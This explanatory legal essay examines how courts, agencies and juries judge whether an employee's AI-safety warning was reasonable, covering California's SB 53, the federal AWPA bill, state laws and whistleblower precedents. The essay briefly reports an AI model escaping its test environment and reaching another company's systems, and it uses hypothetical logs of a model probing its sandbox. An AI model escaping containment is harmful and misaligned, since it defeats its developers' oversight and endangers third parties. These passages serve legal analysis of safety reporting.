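# Who judges whether a technical AI safety concern was reasonable

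## What has to be judged, and when

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. To be protected, a worker must usually have had a reasonable belief that the report was true. A court can apply this test without much help when the report is about a forged invoice or a missing guard on a machine. The test is harder to apply when an employee warns that an advanced AI system might escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, because specialists disagree about the evidence for such warnings. Somebody outside the company still has to decide whether the employee was being reasonable.

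In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who had seen that risk beforehand and told a government body. To extend their example, suppose the company dismisses her a month after her report, citing poor performance, and she sues for retaliation. The company's lawyers could start by arguing that her report was speculation, which the law does not protect, and that the reasons for her dismissal are therefore irrelevant. Someone would then have to rule on whether her concern was reasonable, quite possibly before any trial.

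Two American texts matter most here. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is a law on frontier AI (the most capable models, which take enormous computing power to train). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is a full archive copy. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AWPA, is a bill before the U.S. Congress that six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025.

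### The steps of a retaliation claim

A retaliation claim has four steps, and their order matters. The employee first shows that she made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that her employer cannot legally punish her for making. The report must have the right content and go to the right recipient. SB 53 lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over her or the problem. The AWPA lists regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and a similar set of insiders, and neither law lists the press.

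Next, whoever decided to dismiss her must have known, or at least suspected, that she made the report, since a manager who had never heard of it cannot have punished her for it. This requirement can work against a careful employee. SB 53 obliges large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but an employee who uses it successfully keeps the company from knowing that she made the report, and a later retaliation claim would depend on that knowledge.

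She then has to link the report to the dismissal. Under SB 53, she need only show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. If she does, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The AWPA uses the burdens of proof from the federal statute that protects airline workers, which are much the same.

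Many disputes depend only on those last two steps. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A court could settle that dispute without deciding whether the launch was dangerous.

Reasonableness is judged at the first step. If the employee's belief fails that test, no one goes on to consider why the company dismissed her. The more a law favours employees at the later steps, the harder employers will fight at this one. A company that would later face a "clear and convincing" burden has good reason to try to end the case while the employee still carries the burden.

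Lawyers test the belief in two parts. The subjective part is whether she actually believed what she reported. Her messages from the time and what she said to colleagues will usually show that. An employee who thought the danger absurd but reported it to stall a reorganisation would fail this part. The objective part is whether a reasonable person in her position could have believed it. The AWPA's phrase "reasonably believes" covers both parts, while SB 53's "reasonable cause to believe" emphasises the grounds for the belief. Sincerity is seldom the difficulty in a technical dispute, because few people risk a well-paid job over a danger they think imaginary. The objective part is harder to judge, and it leaves open how much training and experience the reasonable person is assumed to have.

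SB 53 applies a softer test only to its anonymous internal channel, which an employee may use if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger. The ban on retaliation, though, depends on reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use the channel properly and still lack SB 53's protection if her name came out.

### Correct, reasonable, and worth acting on

It is easy to confuse three questions about a warning: whether it was correct, whether it was reasonable given what the employee knew, and whether anyone should have acted on it.

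Suppose an engineer sees logs in which a model repeatedly probes the boundary of its test environment, and she reports that it may break out. Months later, her colleagues discover that a faulty logging tool produced the entries and that the model never probed the boundary. Her concern was mistaken but reasonable. If she had instead reported it with no logs, only a bad feeling about the project, it would be hard to say that she had grounds, even if the model did break out.

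Warnings about risk widen the gap further, because the outcome is weak evidence about whether the warning was right. If twenty employees at twenty companies each accurately report a one-in-twenty chance of a serious accident, on average nineteen of them will see no accident. A judge, official or jury who treated the absence of an accident as proof that the warning was wrong would rule against those nineteen, even though their estimates were correct.

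The AWPA and SB 53 differ on whether being right is enough to protect a worker. The AWPA would protect information about an actual AI violation or about conduct the worker reasonably believes to be one. Under that wording, her belief has to be reasonable only if there was no violation or she cannot prove it. SB 53 has no separate protection for employees who turn out to be right, so the engineer with the bad feeling would still have to show reasonable cause, even if the break-in were front-page news.

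Whether anyone should have acted is a question for managers and regulators, who have to weigh costs and competing risks. A company can consider a reasonable warning and launch anyway, but that does not entitle it to dismiss the person who gave the warning. Under the AWPA, however, the question also arises in the retaliation case, because the bill defines an AI violation, in part, as "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". The employee therefore needs a reasonable belief both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and whoever decides her case needs some idea of what an adequate response would have been.

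### When no rule settles the matter

If an employee reports a breach of law, the adjudicator can compare the report with the text of the law. SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An employee who says the company missed that deadline may have the dates wrong or may have misread what counts as an incident, but the adjudicator knows what the law required.

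Judging a report of danger requires considering how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been, and how good the evidence was, and no statute settles these questions for a particular model. Most American law also leaves out reports of this kind. There is no single federal whistleblower statute. Protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. Federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, however, and courts, according to Sayidali and colleagues, have not taken the phrase to require a catastrophe.

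Both AI texts are attempts to fill that gap, and their wording is similar. Under SB 53, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe her information discloses that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a "catastrophic risk". The AWPA refers to a substantial and specific danger that the development, deployment or use of AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security".

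SB 53 is much narrower than the AWPA. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The AWPA has no casualty threshold or list of incident types, and its phrase "may pose" is looser than SB 53's "pose".

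SB 53 specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable, so its numbers help with only half of the adjudicator's job. A one percent chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll, 100 lives, as the certain loss of 100 people, but the text does not settle whether one percent is "material". An employee who was right about the severity could still lose on the likelihood, which usually has the least data behind it when the AI system is a new kind.

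SB 53 offers a partial way around this. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the law's transparency chapter, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promises a certain test before release and the company skips it, an employee can report the skipped test without making any claim about danger, and that report is far easier to judge. But because the company writes the framework, it may leave out dangers it never thought of or chose not to mention. An employee who warns about one of those dangers has no broken promise to report, and those warnings may matter most.

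SB 53 also limits claims to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who had wanted broad provisions and found them "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats. Nearly everyone who can sue over a danger under SB 53 works on AI risk, so whoever reviews a belief will usually know much less about the subject than the employee who held it. The AWPA, by contrast, covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job.

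### Who decides under each law

A California employee can go directly to court. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must grant appropriate relief if she shows that "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred". At that early hearing, the judge may have to decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that her concern was itself based on reasonable cause. This is a low standard, applied to limited evidence. The order stays in force during an appeal. The final remedies are less clear. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* faults the law for leaving permanent relief and damages vague.

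Under the AWPA she would start with the Department of Labor. If the department had issued no final decision after 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could move to a federal district court, where either side could have a jury. The bill would also void agreements that force such disputes into arbitration. Without that clause, a private arbitrator might rule on the danger. SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains no equivalent.

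Two more states have since copied California's wording. Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, as Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) reports, and Illinois followed in July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The relevant section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses the same tests of belief and danger as California's law, but its definition of catastrophic risk omits a model that evades control. An engineer who feared that a model would evade control, but could not yet say what it would do afterwards, might therefore have a claim in California but not in Connecticut.

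The states differ mainly in who can bring the case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that California lets covered employees sue, while the Illinois law expressly gives no private right to sue. Illinois also leaves retaliation off its list of acts that carry civil penalties. An employee there would have to turn to the state's older Whistleblower Act. The new law extends that act to good-faith reports of violations, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50.

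| Law | Status | Who decides first | What follows, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | A state court, on the employee's suit | Ordinary appeals; no agency stage and no waiting period |
| AWPA (federal) | Bill | The Department of Labor | A federal court, with a jury if a party wants one, after 180 days without a final decision |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | In force since 1 October 2026 | The superior court in Hartford, on the attorney general's suit | Penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, and court orders |
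| Public Act 0538 (Illinois) | In force from 1 January 2027 | No route for the employee under the act itself | Possible suit under the older Whistleblower Act |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions. However, Sayidali and colleagues name New York's general whistleblower law as the exception among state laws that otherwise cover only legal violations.

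The AWPA has barely moved in Congress. As of June 2026, its latest action was still its referral to the Senate's health and labor committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month, Senators Grassley and Coons offered language nearly identical to the AWPA's as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower rules. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider Senate talks on AI safety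 had stalled by late September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. Whether state rules against retaliation would survive depends on the final text.

### After the fact and in advance

In all of these procedures, the adjudicator judges the concern after the company has punished someone. The adjudicator has documents and testimony from both sides, but also knows what happened next, which makes it harder to apply the test of what the employee could reasonably believe beforehand. A juror who has read about the Hugging Face break-in, for example, will find it hard to imagine not expecting it.

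Someone could instead assess the concern in advance, while the employee still has her job and the company can still fix the problem. The evidence is thinner at that stage, and the reviewer is mostly deciding whether anyone should act on the warning, which does not settle whether the belief was reasonable. A regulator may sensibly give a warning low priority because it has more serious ones to deal with. SB 53 provides for a limited version of this review. The attorney general may pass employees' reports on to other authorities and must publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027, but the law does not treat that review as a ruling on the employee's belief.

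There are four main candidates to judge whether a concern was reasonable. A judge can apply the test of a disinterested observer, an imagined person with no stake in the dispute who knows the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. An administrative law judge, who holds hearings inside an agency such as the Department of Labor, or a jury in court can decide after hearing each side's expert witnesses. Regulators or AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, can screen a concern before a lawsuit or without one. Finally, a neutral expert chosen by a court, a panel procedure or an independent body can assess the technical evidence.

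## The disinterested observer

The disinterested observer test comes from disputes between the US government and its employees. A federal employee who thinks her agency punished her for a report can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), whose administrative judges hear such cases first and whose members review them. If she loses there, she can go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which introduced the test in 1999. The judge asks whether a disinterested observer could reasonably have reached the employee's conclusion from the facts available to her. An engineer at a private AI company can't use this system, and neither SB 53 nor the AWPA mentions an observer. But the AWPA would protect what a worker "reasonably believes", and Congress used the same words for federal employees in 1989, so a judge in an AI case could draw on many earlier rulings about what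 they mean.

### The case for an imagined outsider

Suppose that a week before the engineer saw logs of a model probing the boundary of its test environment, her manager had passed her over for promotion. The company's lawyers would certainly bring this up. A grudge may be relevant to whether she sincerely believed in the danger, which is the subjective part of the test. It is irrelevant to the objective part, because it doesn't change the log entries or how a stranger would read them. Congress went further in 2012 and provided that a federal employee's motive does not exclude a disclosure from protection.

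She also does not need to find allies. This could matter a great deal at an AI company, where perhaps only a handful of people can see the evidence, and some of them built the system or own shares in the company. Their silence might mean that they read the logs and saw nothing wrong, that they never read them, or that they want to keep their jobs. Agreement can be just as uninformative if a whole team has persuaded itself that something is wrong. An outsider who reads the logs herself does not have to guess which of these happened.

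The test also excludes hindsight, because the judge gives the observer only the facts available at the time of the report. Whether a quiet year or a disaster follows does not affect the judgment of the employee's concern. She can apply the test herself before she reports anything, by asking what a sensible stranger would make of her file, whereas she cannot know in advance how many colleagues will back her or how events will turn out.

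### Twelve years over college classes

John White ran the off-duty education programme at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where colleges taught service members under contract. According to the Federal Circuit's *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the last ruling in his case, the Air Force spent 1991 and early 1992 developing quality standards for those colleges, called the Bright Flag Quality Education System. The standards covered teachers' qualifications, classroom hours, placement tests, libraries, computers and statistical reporting. The colleges complained to White that the standards duplicated regional accreditors' work, made little academic sense and would cost too much. They also thought the Air Force had rushed the standards without weighing costs against benefits. White passed the complaints on in February 1992, and nothing happened. At a meeting in early May he repeated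 them and warned that some colleges were threatening to pull out, which would leave lower-ranking airmen with fewer chances to study.

On 1 June White's supervisor moved him for 120 days to an administrative job at the same pay. The Air Force openly said it did this because it had "lost confidence" in his ability to support the new standards. The case therefore depended almost entirely on whether White could reasonably believe that he had disclosed gross mismanagement. The kinds of wrongdoing covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 include gross mismanagement and a "substantial and specific danger", the wording that the two AI texts follow.

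An administrative judge dismissed White's appeal that October without holding the hearing he had asked for. In 1994 the full board reversed. *White v. Lachance*, the Department of Justice's brief asking the Supreme Court not to hear the case, sets out the rule the board had used. An employee's belief was reasonable if he was familiar with the conduct he criticised and other employees in a similar position shared his view. White met both conditions because he knew the standards well, and other education officers and many colleges agreed with him. The administrative judge then found that the Air Force had retaliated and ordered it to give him his job back. The board upheld that result in 1996 and again in 1998.

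The board's rule had some merit. The board's members were not experts in running college courses, and the rule let them rely on people who were, without assessing the standards themselves. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, joined the case to challenge the rule. Its lawyers argued that a belief is not reasonable just because several people hold it, since they may all be unreasonable, and that the board had ignored the colleges' possible bias.

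In May 1999, the Federal Circuit ruled for the personnel agency in *Lachance v. White*. The judges held that an employee's "purely subjective perspective" was not enough, "even if shared by other employees", as the Department of Justice quotes them. Shared belief might have some relevance, but the board could not rely on it alone. In a dispute over a written policy, it should at least examine the policy, which it had never done. The judges then replaced the board's rule with the observer test. The department's lawyers compared the new test with probable cause, since a court would not approve a search merely because several police officers shared a suspicion, without asking what facts they had.

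The case went back to the administrative judge, who took more evidence, applied the observer test and found for White again. The judge concluded that in May 1992 there had been a substantial risk that the colleges would leave and that the education programme would suffer badly. In 2003 the full board applied the same test to the same events and found against him. It reasoned that a disinterested observer would have known that the Air Force wanted better courses and had set up a team, including outside experts, to work out how to get them. The observer might well have seen shortcomings in the standards, but would have recognised them as a debatable policy decision.

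### The debatable rule

The Federal Circuit upheld the board in December 2004. The judges noted that Congress had narrowed the law in 1989, replacing "mismanagement" with "gross mismanagement". They concluded that an employee who criticizes a lawful policy is protected only if the agency's error was so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. This rule applies to reports of gross mismanagement but not to reports of lawbreaking, because an employee can reasonably believe that an official broke a statute even if lawyers could argue either side. Whether it applies to reports of danger is a separate question.

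The judges were careful not to let the rule defeat every complaint about policy. They refused the government's request to exclude policy disputes, and they dropped the board's requirement that the error be blatant. They observed that the officials who adopt a policy are not always reasonable. A policy can also start out sensible and then stay in place through inertia, or because nobody wants to admit that it has stopped being useful, and its critics do not have to be unanimous. For contrast, the judges cited a case from another appeals court, in which an employee had alleged that the tax authorities processed a large fraudulent refund for a wealthy taxpayer. The board had called that a normal disagreement between managers, and the other court rejected that description.

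White's evidence still fell short. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the programme. He could show a consensus only among the local ones. Some letters criticised only parts of the standards. The University of Nevada objected to duplicating a library when its campus was close to the base, and the University of Phoenix objected to the cost of evaluations and their overlap with accreditation. White also pointed out that the Air Force had revised the standards repeatedly after his warning and had dropped them by 1996. The judges answered that the wisdom of a programme can be debatable even when an agency ends it.

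White's best document was a 1995 Air Force report that called the benefits of the standards "insignificant" next to the extra work and cost. But its author conceded in her testimony that there was plenty of evidence that "reasonable experts in education could disagree". White's own lawyer also conceded at oral argument that reasonable people could disagree about the programme, and that White would lose if the debatable rule was correct.

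This use of the letters is hard to reconcile with the 1999 ruling, in which the court told the board not to settle the question by counting who agreed with White. Now the court was comparing 13 institutions with 50. It had to, because under the debatable rule the spread of opinion is part of what the observer assesses. This also placed a heavy burden on White. He was at one base in Nevada and had no obvious way to learn what the other 37 or more institutions thought, yet the court counted that gap in the record against him. One of the main attractions of the test is that the observer doesn't rely on headcounts, but that advantage is largely lost where the debatable rule applies.

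### "Irrefragable proof" and the 2012 statute

White had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to review another part of the 1999 ruling. Courts presume that public officials do their duty correctly, fairly, in good faith and according to law. White argued that the Federal Circuit was now requiring employees to overcome this presumption with "irrefragable proof", proof that nobody could refute. The statute required only reasonable grounds for a belief, and an employee who had no more than that could never produce such proof.

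The Department of Justice replied that the court had imposed no such requirement. It argued that the presumption governed whether gross mismanagement had actually occurred, and so was relevant to, but did not decide, what an employee could reasonably believe. Yet in the same brief the department defended irrefragable proof as the established standard for overcoming the presumption. Even the milder reading would have made the observer less disinterested, because the observer would have started out convinced that officials act correctly.

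The government made the argument again before the board, which rejected it in 2003. By the following year the government had dropped it, and the Federal Circuit stated outright that the law does not require such proof. Congress settled the question in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which lets an employee rebut the presumption with substantial evidence, a much lower standard. The act also adds the observer test to section 2302(b) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, where it covers every kind of protected report, including reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If a federal employee warns that an AI system is dangerous and then claims retaliation, the board must apply that test to the warning.

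### What the observer knows

The observer knows the "essential facts", so the judge can leave out background that makes no difference. But the essential facts include those that weaken the employee's claim. In White's case, they included the Air Force's reasons for wanting standards and the fact that outside experts helped develop them. Similarly, an AI engineer who reports that a model was probing its boundary cannot leave out that her colleagues had instructed it to look for weaknesses.

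These facts must be "known to and readily ascertainable by" the employee. The observer therefore knows what the employee knew and what she could easily have found out, so refusing to look does not help her case. Suppose again that a faulty logging tool produced the entries that alarmed her. The observer knows that the entries may be false if the company's internal list of software bugs already included the fault and she could have opened that list in a minute, but not if her colleagues discovered the fault only months later.

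The same phrase also limits the employer. The Federal Circuit held that an agency cannot defeat a claim with information that the employee could not reasonably have obtained when she spoke up. If this rule were applied to an AI company, managers who withheld reassuring test results from an engineer could not later use them to show that her fear was unreasonable. A company that expects to rely on its test results therefore has good reason to show them to worried employees.

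Both sides in White's case cited reports that came out after May 1992, and the court held that these counted only so far as they reflected information available to him at the time. The 1995 report's assessment of how the standards were working in practice was of little use to him, since nobody could have observed that in May 1992. If the report had reprinted cost estimates that were already in his office files in 1992, he could have relied on them. The same rule would apply to an investigation after an AI accident. Log entries from before the engineer's report would count, but the later discovery of what caused the accident would not, because considering it would shift the question to whether she had been proved right.

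The last phrase, "could reasonably conclude", favors the employee most. "Could" allows for more than one reasonable conclusion from the same facts, so the judge does not have to agree with her or think she was probably right. In White's case, though, the debatable rule removed much of that advantage. If gross mismanagement means an error that reasonable people could not debate, the observer has to be able to conclude that no reasonable person would defend the policy, which is difficult if there is almost any sign of serious disagreement. The judges also ended by deciding what an observer "would have concluded" about the standards, which is a stricter test than what an observer could conclude.

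### An AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs

On 22 September 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled on a federal employee's complaint about an AI system (no. 25-1114). The employee had been a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the technologists the government brings in to work inside its agencies. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) gives the employee's account. He joined the Department of Veterans Affairs in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. The department was using an AI tool to sort what veterans wrote on their claims into official categories. The department expected the tool to take three to five days off each decision and save $1.5 million in labour.

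The fellow tested the tool and found that it made wrong predictions. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the data did not support the gains claimed for it. He then analysed 716,000 claims and calculated that the tool was delaying them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. In April, with the department's approval, he published a blog post about the problems. The department repackaged the tool as a new version without changing the underlying classifier (the part that makes the predictions), and resumed using it on live claims. He took his objections to the chief technology officer in May.

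By July the department had withdrawn the tool, on the grounds that the model probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending the fellow's contract. The department removed him on 7 July, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

The MSPB dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it never reached the merits. At that stage an employee only has to allege facts that, if true, would amount to a protected disclosure. FedManager's *MSPB Must Determine Jurisdiction Over IRA Claims On Face Of Complainant's Allegations* describes an earlier case against the same department, in which a doctor had criticised spending on hepatitis C drugs. The department backed its motion to dismiss with affidavits and deposition testimony, and the administrative judge granted the motion. The case led to the rule that the board must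 look only at the employee's allegations when it decides whether it can hear a case.

The Federal Circuit reversed the board's dismissal of the fellow's appeal and described his disclosures as "detailed and facially well-supported". The department handles more than 1.5 million claims a year, and the court found it plausible that running an unmodified tool on live claims was a serious error beyond reasonable debate. In a concurring opinion, at least one judge cautioned that the ruling should not discourage experiments meant to clear the claims backlog, but added that the department appeared to have been "unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

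The court held only that the fellow's allegations were enough for his case to proceed. It did not decide whether his belief was reasonable or whether the department had retaliated, and those questions were still open more than five years after he lost his job.

The ruling gives some idea of what an employee needs to get started. In the Federal Circuit's *Kulkarni v. MSPB* (2025), two other employees of the same department argued that their allegations of gross mismanagement must be sufficient because internal disciplinary bodies had substantiated them. The court rejected the argument. An administrative judge had found that some of their disclosures repeated the legal standard without alleging any facts. The fellow, by contrast, brought measurements of the very thing the tool was supposed to improve. He could also say that the department put the same classifier back into use after he showed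 it the problem, which resembles the inertia the judges described in 2004.

The fellow may also have stronger later evidence than White. White relied on the end of a programme four years after his warning, whereas the department withdrew its tool within about two months of the fellow's complaint to the chief technology officer. The department's stated reason concerned the model he had tested, so the board could treat it as reflecting facts he already had.

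At a hearing, though, the department could produce favourable evidence of its own. Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Using machine learning to deliver veterans' benefits faster*, a government web page about what appears to be the same tool under another name, reports that it processed more than 400,000 claims without human intervention and saved $1.5 million in direct labour costs. Both accounts could be true, because a tool can save clerks time when a claim arrives and still lengthen the veteran's wait if other staff have to correct its mistakes later.

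### How much the observer understands

The observer needs some knowledge of data to weigh those two accounts, and the main objection to the test is that it doesn't specify how much. The judge knows which facts to give the observer, but not what education to assume the observer has.

Published figures on the tool show how much this can matter. Oguntade (2021), in *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap*, compared claims that the tool set up with claims that staff set up by hand. The tool entered a claim into the system about five hours sooner than staff did. After that, classifying the veteran's conditions took an average of 62 days for the tool's claims and 55 days for the staff's, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual claims varied) of 68 days in both groups.

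An observer untrained in statistics might dismiss a seven-day gap as noise beside a 68-day spread. Whether that is right depends on the number of claims. With 100 claims in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. With 100,000 in each, the typical chance difference would be about seven hours, so a seven-day gap would be very strong evidence of a real difference. A trained observer would also want to know whether the tool had received harder claims than the staff, because that might explain the gap. The same numbers could therefore make the employee's belief look baseless, well founded or premature, depending on which observer the judge imagines.

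An observer's lack of training can help the employee, because an untrained observer could accept as reasonable a belief that no competent engineer would hold. For example, if a model writes that it wants to escape, a stranger may be terrified, while a specialist who knows that the prompt asked for a science fiction story will not be worried.

The best reply is that the employee's expertise is part of the facts the observer is given. The observer knows what this employee knew and could readily find out. For an experienced engineer, that may include knowing that similar log entries came before a break-out in an earlier test, or that a certain logging tool often produces false ones. The judge can give the observer such facts along with the logs, and the observer then needs only ordinary good sense to draw a conclusion. There is some precedent for taking expertise into account. The Department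 of Justice cited a 1992 case in which the Federal Circuit considered an employee's "extensive experience" in his job and found that his belief in a violation of banking law was unreasonable. Experience can evidently count against an employee, presumably because someone with that background ought to know better.

This test works well when the engineer can state what she knows as a series of facts. It works less well when she has read thousands of logs and can see that a new batch looks wrong, but cannot fully explain why. The judge also has to learn the facts from somebody and decide which are true. Without help, the judge may assume that the observer understands only as much as the judge does, and may then rule that no observer could have shared the engineer's fear just because the judge did not understand it. In some other retaliation cases, adjudicators instead hear expert witnesses to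 determine what a reasonable specialist with the employee's training and experience could have believed.

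## Administrative law judges and juries hearing expert witnesses

The reasonable specialist standard comes mostly from cases about financial fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies from retaliation for reporting fraud or breaches of securities rules. The Department of Labor hears their claims first, and its Administrative Review Board decides appeals within the department.

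The leading statement of the test is the U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board's decision in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011). Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for a company that ran drug trials and had reported that colleagues were falsifying trial data. An administrative law judge (ALJ) dismissed their claims without a hearing, and the board revived them. The board held that the objective part of reasonable belief depends on what a reasonable person could believe in the same circumstances and with the "same training and experience" as the employee.

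The disinterested observer is a stranger who is given the facts the employee had, while the reasonable specialist also has her training. The difference matters most for an engineer who cannot fully explain why a batch of logs looks wrong to her. Under the specialist test, her lawyer can call another engineer with similar experience, show him the batch, and ask whether it could have alarmed a competent person. The witness doesn't have to say that the model was dangerous, or even that he would have reported it himself.

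The test is also less demanding for people who know less. The AWPA would cover every worker at an AI company, including a receptionist who overhears two engineers discussing a break-out, and a reasonable receptionist could believe what they said. SB 53 covers only risk staff, so the imagined person would nearly always be an expert and the test would be more demanding.

Neither AI text specifies which test applies. A worker with an AWPA claim would start at the Department of Labor, whose judges are used to following *Sylvester*. But the bill shares its wording with the law for federal employees, so each side could cite a long line of rulings for its own view of who the reasonable person is.

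### What a specialist should have checked

Training can also count against an employee. In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board*, three former employees of a large funeral and cemetery company claimed protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. *5th Cir. Upholds SOX Decision of No Protected Activity* (Jottings By An Employer's Lawyer, 2008) reports that their complaints included the company's failure to report problems with software that calculated payoff amounts. An ALJ heard the evidence and ruled against them, and the board agreed. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the decision in 2008, holding that none of the three had made a protected report.

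The judges accepted that a mistaken belief can be protected if it is reasonable, as The Employment Law Group's *Fifth Circuit Decision Clarifies the Scope of Protected Conduct Under SOX* notes. But one of the three whistleblowers was a certified public accountant who had objected to how the company accounted for revenue, so the judges asked what an accounting expert would have believed and found her belief unreasonable by that standard. They might have found the same belief reasonable in an employee who had the same evidence but no accounting training.

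The British Employment Appeal Tribunal used a surgical example to make the same point in *Korashi v. Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board*, a hospital doctor's claim in Wales that was decided in 2011 and reported in 2012. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that their information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or a danger to health or safety. The tribunal imagined a healthy young man who dies on the operating table while surgeons treat a sports injury. A lay person might reasonably conclude that somebody was at fault, while an experienced surgeon, who knows the risks of the procedure and perhaps what happened in the room, might reasonably conclude something different. The tribunal held that the surgeon's opinion deserves more respect because of that knowledge, but that the surgeon should also look at the records before accusing anyone.

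For an AI engineer, the equivalent of the patient's records might be the prompt the model was answering, the instructions her colleagues had given it, and the list of known faults in the logging tool. Unlike a receptionist who saw a single alarming line of output, an engineer would know these existed, so the company's expert would ask why she hadn't checked them.

*Sylvester* largely favours the employee on how much checking is enough. The Employment Law Group's *Sylvester v. Parexel International* describes the ruling as letting people report wrongdoing without first completing an in-depth investigation. This can be reconciled with *Allen* and *Korashi* by asking how difficult each check would have been for the person concerned. An engineer who could open the prompt in a minute should open it. If the check would take three weeks and require access to another team's servers, she shouldn't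 have to wait, particularly if the company plans to release the model on Friday. The imagined specialist also shares the employee's circumstances, so a company that denied her access to a file would have trouble arguing that she should have read it.

### A claim inside the Department of Labor

If Congress passes the AWPA and the dismissed engineer files a complaint, the Department of Labor would probably give it to an investigator at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, as it does under similar statutes. The investigator would collect documents, interview witnesses and ask the company to respond. The airline workers' statute, from which the AWPA takes its burdens of proof, allows 60 days for this, but investigations often take longer. The investigator decides only whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and will rarely have the background to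 interpret a model's logs.

Either side can object to the result within 30 days and get a hearing before an ALJ, who considers the case afresh. Before the hearing, both sides exchange documents, question each other's witnesses under oath, and hand over reports in which their experts explain their opinions and the basis for them. At the hearing, the engineer, her manager and the experts testify. The lawyers cross-examine them, and the ALJ can ask questions too. The formal rules of evidence don't apply, so an ALJ can admit unusual expert evidence and decide later how much weight to give it.

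The ALJ then writes a decision that explains which witnesses were believable and whether the engineer's concern was reasonable. The engineer has to prove that it was. A truck driver with a safety complaint faced the same requirement in a 2007 ruling summarised in the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*. The losing side can appeal to the Administrative Review Board, whose members decide legal questions for themselves but accept the ALJ's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The last stage is a federal appeals court, which *Allen* reached.

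### Four lung specialists

ALJs at the Department of Labor also decide claims for black lung benefits, which go to coal miners disabled by dust. Employers often contest these claims with their own doctors, so the cases illustrate how an ALJ chooses between experts. LAW.co's *Central Appalachian Coal Company v. DOWCP* (2026) reproduces a Fourth Circuit ruling of 20 August 2026 on one such choice.

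Richard Estudillo worked in underground mines in West Virginia, mainly as an electrician, between 1973 and 1985. He claimed benefits in November 2020. Two doctors concluded that coal dust had contributed to his lung disease, and two doctors for his former employer concluded that it had not. All four were board-certified lung specialists, and the administrative law judge considered them equally qualified.

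The doctors on both sides were interpreting the same breathing tests, which measured how much air the miner, Estudillo, could force out in a second. A result of 1.73 litres or less counted towards disability. In the first test he managed 1.28 litres, and 1.53 after taking a drug that opens the airways. In the second he managed 0.87 litres, and 1.72 after the drug. The employer's doctors accurately emphasised that his airflow improved after the drug, which is typical of asthma, and one of the miner's doctors accurately emphasised that it was still obstructed.

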